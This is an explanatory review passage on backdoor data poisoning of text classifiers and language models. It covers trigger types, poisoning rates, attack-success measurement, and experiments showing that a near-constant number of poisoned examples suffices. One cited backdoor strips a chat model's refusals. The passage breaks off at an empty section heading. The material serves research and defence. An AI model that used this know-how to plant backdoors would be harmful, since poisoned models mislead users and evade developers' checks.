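# Backdoor data poisoning of language classifiers, and early stopping as a defence

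## What is a backdoored text classifier, and how is the damage measured?

A text classifier is a program that gives each piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters and abuse filters are classifiers, as are programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, a common example in research. A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and a target label that an attacker has chosen. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a sentence form or a style, and the backdoor has no effect on text without it. For example, a backdoored sentiment classifier might label reviews of most films as accurately as any other classifier, but label every review of one particular film positive, even the negative ones.

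An attacker can create a backdoor by data poisoning, which means planting examples in the model's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. Dai, Chen and Li (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a text classifier in the same way, inserting a sentence instead of a patch. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of neural network.

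### Training a sentiment classifier

Most classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name, trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, largely by hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and having the network predict them. BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but much of the published evidence on backdoored classifiers comes from it and closely related models.

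Fine-tuning turns such a model into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues add a single output layer, which produces a probability for each label, then adjust all the network's parameters (110 million numbers in the smaller BERT). For sentiment, they use SST-2, a set of about 67,000 film-review sentences and fragments labelled positive or negative.

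The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. For classification it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset. If the label is "positive" and the model gives it 90%, the loss is about 0.1; at 10% it is 2.3. After each small batch of examples, the training program shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the shift. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and Devlin and colleagues train for three epochs.

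Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on them. The share it classifies correctly is the validation accuracy, which developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also commonly stop training when validation accuracy peaks. As a defence against poisoning, early stopping means deliberately ending training before that peak.

### Poisoned examples and triggers

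Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is true. Training lowers the loss on whatever labels the dataset contains, and with poisoned examples in the set the total has two parts:

total loss = Σ over clean examples of −log *p*(given label) + Σ over poisoned examples of −log *p*(target label)

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker's aim in essentially this form. A model that links the trigger to the target label lowers the second sum. The first sum hardly changes because the trigger seldom or never occurs in clean examples, so the model can learn the backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task.

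The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the training set. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, a study of how to filter out poisoned examples, concentrate on a rate of 20%, or about 13,500 examples in SST-2. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, plant at most 50 in the same dataset, which is about 0.07%, or 0.7% if only the dataset's whole sentences are counted. Rates from different papers aren't always comparable, because papers calculate them differently. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) divides by the number of clean examples, so a rate of 20% would be 16.7% of the combined set. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class, which is 5% of the whole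 in a balanced two-label dataset.

In wrong-label ("dirty-label") poisoning, the attacker plants examples with false labels, such as a hostile review that contains the trigger and is labelled positive. In correct-label ("clean-label") poisoning, a human reader would accept the label, as with a favourable review that contains the trigger and is labelled positive. An attacker has to use correct-label poisoning when someone else does the labelling, for instance when the attacker can post reviews but hired annotators label them. NIST considers it more realistic to assume that the attacker doesn't control the labels, and adds that correct-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

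Triggers fall into a handful of types. The simplest is a rare word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, explain that a common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated text and reveal the attack. Dai and colleagues' trigger was a whole inserted sentence, which reads more naturally than a stray word but can still break the flow of a text. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, use sentence structure as the trigger. They insert nothing, and instead paraphrase the text into an unusual grammatical pattern, such as one that opens with a subordinate clause. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack whose trigger is a style, with text rewritten in the manner of the Bible or of poetry. The synonym trigger is a pattern of word choice, in which the attacker swaps several words for near-equivalents. Rare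 words, inserted phrases and sentence structures are still used to test new defences in late 2026.

Wallace and colleagues chose trigger phrases that occur in ordinary writing, such as the title of a film. They also showed that poisoned examples can work without containing the trigger phrase, so a defender who learned the phrase could not find those examples by searching for it.

### What the attacker and the defender control

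Studies differ in how much power they give the attacker. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), most of the literature follows the 2017 work on images and lets the attacker run the training as well as supply the data, as could happen if a firm outsourced the whole job to a dishonest contractor. Data poisoning in the narrower sense gives the attacker much less power. In the experiments of Wallace and colleagues, the attacker adds a small number of examples but has no access to the model's parameters, and the victim then trains as usual. Changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the moment of stopping can count as a defence only because the victim still controls them.

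The attacker also needs the trigger to appear in the texts that the finished classifier reads. NIST therefore lists control over test inputs, alongside control over training data, as a requirement of backdoor attacks. This seems right for a rare word or an odd sentence pattern, which few people would produce by accident, but it does not hold for the phrases used by Wallace and colleagues. If the trigger is the name of a phone, customers activate the backdoor whenever they mention the phone, and a company that uses the classifier to survey opinion gets misleading results even if the attacker does nothing more.

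The defender holds the full training set and the model but does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether anyone has poisoned the data. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that the defender therefore cannot measure the attack. The defender can measure accuracy on held-out clean text, but Cheng and colleagues observe that a good result there lowers suspicion, because the backdoor stays dormant throughout the check.

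Poisoning the data is different from tampering with a model's weights (its parameters) before release, which Kurita and colleagues studied. Their attacker publishes a doctored copy of a pretrained model, and the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. In most of their sentiment experiments, the backdoor survived nearly intact. Searching the fine-tuning data for poisoned examples would be useless against this attack, because there are none. Shortening the fine-tuning also looks unpromising and might even help the attacker, since Kurita and colleagues treat fine-tuning's tendency to overwrite the backdoor as an obstacle to the attack. Defences tested against poisoned data therefore need separate tests against doctored weights.

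An outsider could get examples into a training set fairly easily because of where the data comes from. Wallace et al. mention labels that come from users, such as spam flags on email, and text scraped from the web, much of which nobody inspects by hand. He et al. add public dataset-hosting sites, where any user can upload a dataset and quality control is often loose. NIST judges that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Wallace et al. also cite unsophisticated attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot. These attempts show that people do tamper with training data, though neither involved a planted backdoor of the kind that researchers build in experiments.

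### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers who have planted a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can measure the effect with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that wrongly receive the target label. *BITE* (2022) computes this rate only over inputs whose true label differs from the target label, as do Kurita and colleagues, who call it the "label flip rate". If the target label were positive and the test included positive reviews, an unpoisoned classifier that made no errors would have an attack success rate of 50% on a balanced set, because it would correctly label half the reviews positive.

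Suppose researchers have poisoned a sentiment classifier so that a film title triggers the label "positive". Following the test of Wallace and colleagues, they take 100 negative sentences from the validation set and replace each sentence's central noun phrase with the title. If the poisoned classifier labels 60 of them positive, the attack success rate is 60%. They then fine-tune a second classifier in the same way on the same data, minus the poisoned examples, and it labels 5 of the 100 sentences positive. No backdoor caused those five mistakes, so the effect of the poisoning is 55 percentage points. With only 100 sentences, a measured 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 50% and 70%, so a gap of a few points between two attacks or two defences means little.

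A backdoor barely changes a classifier's accuracy on clean text. In the sentiment experiments of Wallace et al., validation accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst, a difference of one sentence among the 872 in SST-2's validation set. He et al. used far more poisoned data and measured 91.9% to 92.5% for their backdoored models, against 92.4% for the unpoisoned one.

### Subtracting the unpoisoned baseline

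Correcting for the five ordinary mistakes in the example makes a modest difference, but with some triggers the correction is large enough to change the conclusion. He and colleagues ran an unpoisoned BERT on SST-2 inputs containing each of four triggers. It gave the target label (here "negative", on positive sentences) in 2.4% to 22.4% of cases, depending on the trigger. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, had earlier made the same comparison for text in an altered style and found a far higher baseline. They proposed measuring a backdoor's strength by the difference in this rate between the poisoned and unpoisoned models.

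| Trigger (BERT, SST-2) | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | Difference (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 2.4% | 100.0% | 97.6 | He and colleagues |
| Rare word | 7.0% | 100.0% | 93.0 | He and colleagues |
| Sentence structure | 10.1% | 95.9% | 85.8 | He and colleagues |
| Synonym choice | 22.4% | 97.7% | 75.3 | He and colleagues |
| Style (poetry) | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 | Shen and colleagues |

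All five attacks have similar raw success rates, but most of the last one's 93.4% is not due to the backdoor. Shen and colleagues attribute the excess to two effects of rewriting sentences as verse. The rewritten text can be so unlike the training data that the model misclassifies it; they classed 21.1% of the poetry-style test inputs as unusual in this sense. Rewriting can also change a sentence's meaning, so that a negative remark becomes positive and the label counted as wrong is actually correct.

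The baseline also depends on the task. On OLID, a collection of posts labelled for offensive language, He and colleagues' unpoisoned BERT classified 56.5% of the offensive posts as inoffensive after the sentence-structure paraphrase. A defence that lowered the attack success rate to 57% there would have removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, even though it would look like a failure.

Researchers also can't take a baseline from another paper. For the sentence-structure trigger, Shen and colleagues measured a baseline of 25.5% and He and colleagues measured 10.1%, although both used BERT and SST-2.

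Subtracting the baseline also has a weakness, because a high baseline limits how large the difference can be. If an unpoisoned model already mislabels 79.5% of the triggered inputs, a perfect backdoor could add only 20.5 points. The poetry trigger added 13.9 points, about two-thirds of that maximum, so it may be a stronger backdoor than the difference alone suggests. Reporting the rates for both the poisoned and unpoisoned models is therefore more informative than reporting only the raw success rate or only the difference.

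## How few poisoned examples can change a classifier's predictions?

He and colleagues used about 13,500 poisoned examples to reach the near-perfect success rates in the table above. Three experiments published between 2019 and 2023 used at most 500 each and still flipped a large share of the predictions they targeted.

### One hundred film reviews and a recurrent network

The earliest of the three is *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, in which Dai and colleagues used a whole sentence as the trigger. Their classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They trained it on 10,000 film reviews from IMDB, half positive and half negative, and added between 50 and 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned reviews were negative ones that contained the trigger sentence but were labelled "positive". To test the classifier,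 they put the same sentence into 300 other negative reviews and counted how many it labelled positive. They ran every setting five times and averaged the results.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training set | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 | 5% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

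Later papers usually cite a success rate of about 95% with 1% of the data poisoned (about 96% in the journal version). This is the highest of the three results for 100 poisoned examples, and the shortest trigger gave 82%. The success rate fell quickly with fewer than 100 examples, and it was already so high at 200 that adding more could raise it only slightly.

Clean accuracy was 84.5% without poisoning and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it. The small losses did not grow steadily with the number of poisoned examples. A model trained with 400 poisoned examples had the lowest accuracy, 83.5%, while one trained with 500 scored 84.3%.

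Dai and colleagues did not run the unpoisoned classifier on reviews containing the trigger sentences, so the baseline can only be estimated roughly. The unpoisoned classifier got 15.5% of ordinary reviews wrong. If it erred equally often on negative and positive reviews, ordinary mistakes would account for about 15 points of every figure in the table. The poisoning would then account for about 80 points of the 95.5% and about 42 points of the 57.5%. Inserting a trigger probably does not raise an unpoisoned classifier's error rate much. When Shen and colleagues gave an unpoisoned BERT texts with inserted trigger words, it chose the target label for 8.9% of them on SST-2 and 8.2% on OLID.

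In *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, the same group repeated the attack on four datasets with six trigger sentences, for a total of 24 backdoored models. They again saw no effect on clean accuracy, so the first result holds beyond one set of reviews. The study adds little about how few poisoned examples are enough, because the researchers chose poisoning rates high enough to guarantee at least 90% success.

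### Fifty examples that name the phrase

Wallace and colleagues moved to a pretrained model, RoBERTa Base, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer on more text. They fine-tuned it on the 67,439 training examples of SST-2 with up to 50 poisoned examples added. Their three trigger phrases were the title of a James Bond film, the name of a research conference and an insulting description of an actor. For each phrase, they prepared a separate set of 100 negative test sentences.

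In the simpler version of the attack, the poisoned examples were negative sentences that contained the phrase but were labelled "positive". Fifty of them produced a 100% success rate for all three phrases. The result for the insult is the most surprising, since RoBERTa had presumably learned in pretraining that such words are hostile. Wallace and colleagues included negative phrases because they expected these to be hard to turn into triggers for a positive label.

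Fifty examples make up 0.07% of the training set here, compared with 0.5% in the LSTM experiment, but the gap disappears if SST-2's sentence fragments are not counted. The two experiments also differ in model, trigger and text length, so they cannot show whether a pretrained model is easier to poison than an LSTM.

A perfect score on 100 sentences is compatible with a true rate as low as about 96%. That margin hardly matters here, but three phrases are a small sample for generalising to any phrase an attacker might choose. Wallace and colleagues say they had to train dozens of models for each phrase and did not pick the phrases for their results. The form of the test sentences may matter more. The phrase always replaced the central noun phrase of a single sentence, so each sentence criticised the film directly. The test did not include long reviews that mention the film only once in passing,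 which might be harder to flip.

### Fifty examples that never mention it

Wallace and colleagues focused mainly on a second kind of poisoned example, which shares no words with the trigger phrase. They found these examples by automated search. Fifty of them made the classifier label 49% of the negative sentences about the film as positive. With 100 test sentences, the true rate could be between about 39% and 59%. The attack worked better for some phrases than others, but it had some effect on all three.

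Leaving out the phrase therefore reduced the attack's effect by about half in this case. The remaining effect could still distort a survey of opinion. Suppose a studio collects 1,000 reviews of the film, 600 positive and 400 negative. A classifier that labels 49% of the negative reviews as positive and makes no other mistakes would report 796 positive reviews, so the film's approval would appear to be 80% instead of 60%.

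Later work found a similar contrast in newer and larger models. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) repeated the comparison with 50 poisoned examples, 20 phrases and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Success rates were about 90% to over 99% when the examples named the phrase, and about 39% to 87% when they were of the kind Wallace and colleagues devised.

A similar gap appeared outside classification, when Wallace and colleagues poisoned a German-to-English translation model to mistranslate the name of a drink. With more than 30 examples that named the drink, the model mistranslated it every time. Examples that avoided the full name began to work only when there were more than 50, and with 150 they succeeded a little over 40% of the time, even though the researchers had relaxed their rule to allow one word of the name.

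A model can learn something about a phrase from texts that don't contain it because a neural network uses the same parameters for every input. A training step on one sentence changes those parameters, which also changes the model's predictions on other sentences, even ones that share no words with it. These side effects are usually small and point in no particular direction, but those of the poisoned examples combine to make the model more likely to classify sentences about the film as positive.

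Poisoned examples may work because the model represents them internally much as it represents sentences with the trigger phrase, so that a label learned for one carries over to the other. Wallace and colleagues checked this by plotting RoBERTa's internal representations of 10 poisoned examples, 20 test sentences about the film and 700 ordinary training examples. Before poisoning, many of the poisoned examples lay farther from the film sentences than the ordinary examples did, so they concluded that resemblance could not be the only cause. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot for a single phrase, and the mechanism remains only partly understood.

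### Instruction-tuned models and unfamiliar tasks

Both experiments so far trained and tested a classifier on the same task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether a backdoor spreads to tasks that were absent from the training data. Instruction tuning trains a language model further on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction in ordinary language. The resulting model can attempt new tasks from their descriptions alone, so one user can use it to classify sentiment and another to filter abuse.

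The researchers trained versions of T5, a language model from Google, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half on sentiment and half on toxic language. They planted the poisoned examples in five of these datasets and trained for ten epochs. Then they tested the model on thirteen unseen classification tasks, four on sentiment and nine on insults, threats, hate speech and similar abuse. Their main trigger phrase was "James Bond". They used software to insert the trigger into texts whose correct label was the negative one, such as "toxic" or "negative review", and counted how often the model gave the favourable label instead.

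With 100 wrong-label examples, the three-billion-parameter model misclassified an average of 92.8% of these texts across the thirteen tasks. The backdoor had thus come to link the phrase with favourable labels beyond film reviews. One attack can therefore harm more people. For example, a firm that builds an abuse filter on somebody else's instruction-tuned model can inherit the backdoor even if it checks every example of its own.

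Correct-label poisoning was weaker than wrong-label poisoning. The rates were 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400, so even 400 correct-label examples had less effect than 100 wrong-label ones. Wan and colleagues found correct-label poisoning ineffective with fewer than 100 examples.

The loss function from the previous section suggests why false labels are so much stronger. A model that can already classify sentiment might give the label "positive" a probability of 95% for a favourable sentence about James Bond. The loss is then about 0.05, and training has almost nothing left to correct. For a hostile sentence with the same label, the probability might be 5% and the loss 3.0. The hostile words can't account for the label, and the phrase "James Bond" is the one thing the poisoned examples have in common, so linking the phrase to the label is an easy way to reduce the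 loss. When the label is correct, the favourable words already account for it, and the phrase contributes only part of the prediction.

A hundred poisoned examples among roughly 5,000 is about 2% of the training set, nearly thirty times the share in the SST-2 experiment, and 400 is about 8%. These percentages don't show whether an attacker would need proportionally more examples in a larger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that, in the pretraining of much larger language models, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage.

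The 92.8% is also less exact than it looks, because Wan and colleagues report that results varied between training runs. Success generally rose with the number of poisoned examples, for instance, but their 11-billion-parameter model departed from this trend at 200 examples. When they repeated the experiment three times on the three-billion-parameter model and averaged the runs, the rise was mostly steady. A separate comparison in the same paper, also with 100 wrong-label examples, gave 69.2% on the unseen sentiment tasks and 70.7% on the unseen abuse tasks, more than 20 points below the main result. Differences of a few points between settings in this experiment therefore deserve little weight. The 37-point gap between wrong-label and correct-label poisoning is harder to attribute to chance.

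Wan and colleagues tried four other trigger phrases, including the insult to an actor from the earlier study. All four worked to a substantial degree, though some worked better than others. The researchers also reversed the attack, making "James Bond" a trigger for negative labels, with a success rate of 81%.

### Why validation accuracy does not reveal the attack

In all three experiments the poisoned models did about as well on ordinary text as unpoisoned ones. Wallace and colleagues measured a drop of at most 0.1 percentage points, and Wan and colleagues found no effect at all. The cause is arithmetical. A backdoor can lower validation accuracy only through validation texts that contain the trigger and have a different true label from the target:

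drop in accuracy ≈ (share of validation texts that contain the trigger and have another true label) × (share of those that the backdoor flips)

If 3 of 10,000 validation reviews are negative reviews of the film, a backdoor that flips the model's predictions on all three lowers accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. Developers would not notice, because retraining the same model on the same data commonly changes accuracy by more than that. If the trigger is a made-up sentence that appears in no validation text, accuracy does not drop at all, however strong the backdoor is.

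A backdoor is slightly easier to detect when its trigger is a common phrase. If the trigger were the name of a popular phone and 200 of the 10,000 validation texts were complaints about that phone, a backdoor that worked every time would lower accuracy by two points. Even then, the developer would need an unpoisoned model for comparison to notice the drop, and would have to break the errors down by product to find its source.

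That calculation assumes the validation labels are correct. Developers often set aside part of the collected data for validation, so if that data contains poisoned examples, some of them will end up in the validation set. With wrong-label poisoning, a backdoored model gives these examples the attacker's false label, and the developer's software counts the answer as correct, so the backdoor raises the measured accuracy very slightly.

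More testing of the same type would not help. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which studies a small language model with a planted trigger phrase, notes that nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. A tester who guessed correctly, say a film title, could confirm the backdoor by putting the phrase in a few negative sentences. But the attacker can choose any name, product or phrase, and the tester has no reason to try one before another.

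### Searching the training data for the phrase

Sometimes the defender learns the trigger phrase anyway. A studio's staff may notice that the classifier keeps labelling scathing reviews of one film as positive. The obvious next step is to search the training data for the title, delete whatever looks wrong and retrain the classifier.

Searching the training data for the trigger phrase should work well against poisoned examples that contain the phrase and have false labels. In SST-2, the search would find all 50 of them, and a reader would see hostile sentences labelled "positive". The attack with the 100% success rate is therefore also the easiest to undo once someone has noticed it.

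Even a search for single words of the title fails to find the poisoned examples that never mention the phrase, because Wallace and colleagues required that these examples share no token with it. If the dataset contains a few genuine reviews of the film, the defender will find those instead, and deleting them leaves all 50 poisoned examples in place. The defender then has to look for other signs of poisoning, such as odd wording.

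The search also finds correct-label examples, since they contain the phrase, but they are mixed in with genuine favourable mentions, and a reader has no grounds for rejecting any one of them. Relabelling the data by hand doesn't help either, as Wan and colleagues point out, because the new labels would match the old. The defender could delete every example that mentions the phrase, including the genuine ones. This would remove a few reviews if the phrase were a film title, but if it were the name of a company's own product, it could remove much of the data that the classifier most needs.

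## Does more clean data or a larger model weaken the attack?

Adding clean data lowers the share of a training set that is poisoned. Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of a set of 1,000 but only 0.05% of a set of 100,000. If the attack's effect depended on this share, a defender could protect a classifier by collecting more clean data, and attackers would have to plant more examples as datasets grew.

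Adding clean data may not weaken the attack, because the model still trains on every poisoned example once per epoch, so the number of steps that push it towards the backdoor stays the same. Training on clean examples weakens the backdoor only if it reverses those updates, and text without the trigger provides little training signal to do so.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

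The largest test of the dilution idea is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model read about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

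The backdoor caused a model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger one.

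The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more text, so if larger models are easier to poison, their size could have made up for the dilution. The runs with half and double the data avoid this problem because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the results were again similar. Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, using a different backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far, and the poisoning rate made little difference.

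### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning is closer than pretraining to how developers build classifiers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to have a backdoor that stopped it from refusing harmful requests. Even when they varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 100, the attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

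They then repeated the test on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The share needed therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% in the largest. Both models were fine-tuned for a single epoch, so the backdoor formed after training on each poisoned example only once. To prevent it, early stopping would have had to end training before the first epoch was complete.

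Dataset size did have a slight effect. The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-Turbo results, where *n* is the total number of examples and *k* the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*k*)

With no poisoned examples, the formula gives 2/*n*, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by about a tenth, so the success rate climbs towards 100%. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The published coefficients are rounded, so the formula is better for comparing dataset sizes than for predicting exact numbers. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

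The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant within one experiment but differs a lot between experiments. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs of a model that operates software tools. It also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 of them.

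### Clean training after the poison

Clean data weakens the attack more when it comes after the poisoned examples than when it is mixed in with them. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and continued with clean data, the attack's success rate had fallen almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Continuing to pretrain the 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean data also weakened its backdoor, but slowly.

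Clean examples aimed at the backdoor's behaviour worked much faster. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate of the language-switching backdoor below 30%. However, a defender could choose such examples only if they knew what the backdoor does.

These results are compatible with the finding that adding clean data fails to dilute the attack. In a shuffled dataset, poisoned examples keep appearing until the end of training and renew the backdoor, which doesn't happen in a later phase of training on clean data alone. Developers normally shuffle their data, so adding clean examples to the same dataset would not have the effect of a separate clean phase.

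### Is the same true of classifiers?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text that a model generates, such as gibberish, German or compliant answers to harmful requests, rather than labels from a fixed list. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the pretraining attacks as simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. A classifier's backdoor is also simple, since it only has to change one label. The finding may well carry over to classifiers, but these experiments don't test that.

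Most experiments on text classifiers can't settle the question either, because they add poisoned examples to a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rise together. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) is typical. It tests correct-label poisoning at rates from 0.5% to 10% on three datasets. On IMDB film reviews, the attack's success rate was already close to 100% at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from zero at 0.5% to only about 60% at 10%. More poison clearly helped the attacker, but these results don't show whether doubling the clean data as well would have cancelled the gain.

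There is some theory on the question. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a simple poisoned classifier mathematically. They asked how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it has to move an input away from ordinary ones, as the poisoned share shrinks. The answer depends on whether the classifier works with fixed features of the input or learns its own, as modern neural networks do:

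fixed features: trigger strength ∝ share^(−1/2)

learned features: trigger strength ∝ share^(−1/4)

If the poisoned share of the training data falls to a hundredth of its original value, an attack on a classifier with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong. An attack on a classifier that learns features needs a trigger only about three times as strong, because the classifier develops a feature that detects the trigger. Experiments on three image datasets showed the same ordering.

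Seddik and Seddik present this as consistent with the near-constant numbers of poisoned examples found in language models. It explains why dilution is a weaker defence than older theory implied, but not why the number would stay constant. In their formula, a smaller share of poisoned data still requires a stronger trigger, and the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it can't describe a fixed number of poisoned examples.

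### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, on questions that asked for the name of a bird. In 600 poisoned examples, the user had a particular first name, which served as the trigger, and the answer was an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had shown that training on such answers can lead a model to write like someone from the nineteenth century on other subjects.

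After training on the poisoned examples alone, the model wrote this way in 8.1% of its replies to general questions from a user with the trigger name. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for the trigger name and stayed low for other names.

The 71.9% is probably too high, because the language model that judged the replies was lenient. In a parallel experiment with another model, a rater checked 220 replies that the judge had counted and found a coherent nineteenth-century voice in only 55.5% of them. If the same correction applied here, the rate would be about 40%, which is still a large increase.

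In a second experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits. They poisoned 500 training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 by adding a white patch and the false label "7", and included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested the network on pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, though they had never poisoned those digits in training. The network classified 9.8% of these as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

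The amount of data can't explain this increase, because adding the same number of pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra data, so the clean examples extended an existing backdoor to new kinds of input. In the usual sentiment attack, the poisoned examples and the test inputs are both negative sentences, so the digit result gives no reason to expect clean data to strengthen that attack. The result is more relevant to backdoors that spread to unseen tasks, as in the instruction-tuning experiments of Wan and colleagues.

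### Ruling out longer training

Adding data while keeping the number of epochs fixed also adds training steps, and the extra steps might have strengthened the backdoor by themselves. The digit networks all took the same number of steps, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Clarke and colleagues tested this possibility for language models in a third experiment. The poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but training on them can still teach a model to answer in German.

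A model trained on 5,000 such lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it replied in German to the trigger name 72.0% of the time. Without clean lists, even 100,000 poisoned ones raised that rate to at most 4%. The researchers also trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken, and the rate stayed at zero. They matched the steps only for the largest mixture, but the result rules out longer training as the explanation for the largest effect.

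### Separating the trigger from the task

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example in the bird experiment has both a question about birds and the trigger name, so the examples alone can't establish which of the two goes with the old-fashioned answer. Training tends to settle on the link that requires the smaller change to the model. The task takes up much more of each example than the name does, so the behaviour becomes tied mainly to naming birds, and a question about immigration from the same user hardly activates it. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the link to the name.

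On this account, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones, and the experiments mostly support this. General instructions and answers had no effect when they replaced the clean bird names, and the rate of German replies was zero when they replaced all the clean number lists. Classifier training sets fit the condition well, because nearly all their clean examples belong to the same task as the poisoned ones. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, while the same batch could still create a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset.

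The regression model also implies that clean data can help the attack only up to a limit, which depends on the number of poisoned examples. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, the limit is 77% of the full behaviour for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500. In the experiment with number lists, the attack did need a minimum number of poisoned examples. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave a rate of 18% and 1,500 gave 70%.

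Dilution did work when the number of poisoned examples was close to that minimum. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rate in either of two runs was 24% among 25,000 clean lists and 2% among 200,000. The backdoor faded once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, it persisted even among 400,000 clean ones. A defender could rely on dilution only if they knew that the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum for that model and task.

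The design of the Llama experiment may explain why clean data had almost no effect in one study and a large one in the other. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse. Even their smallest datasets therefore contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The rest of the clean data was harmless instructions of other kinds.

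### Larger models

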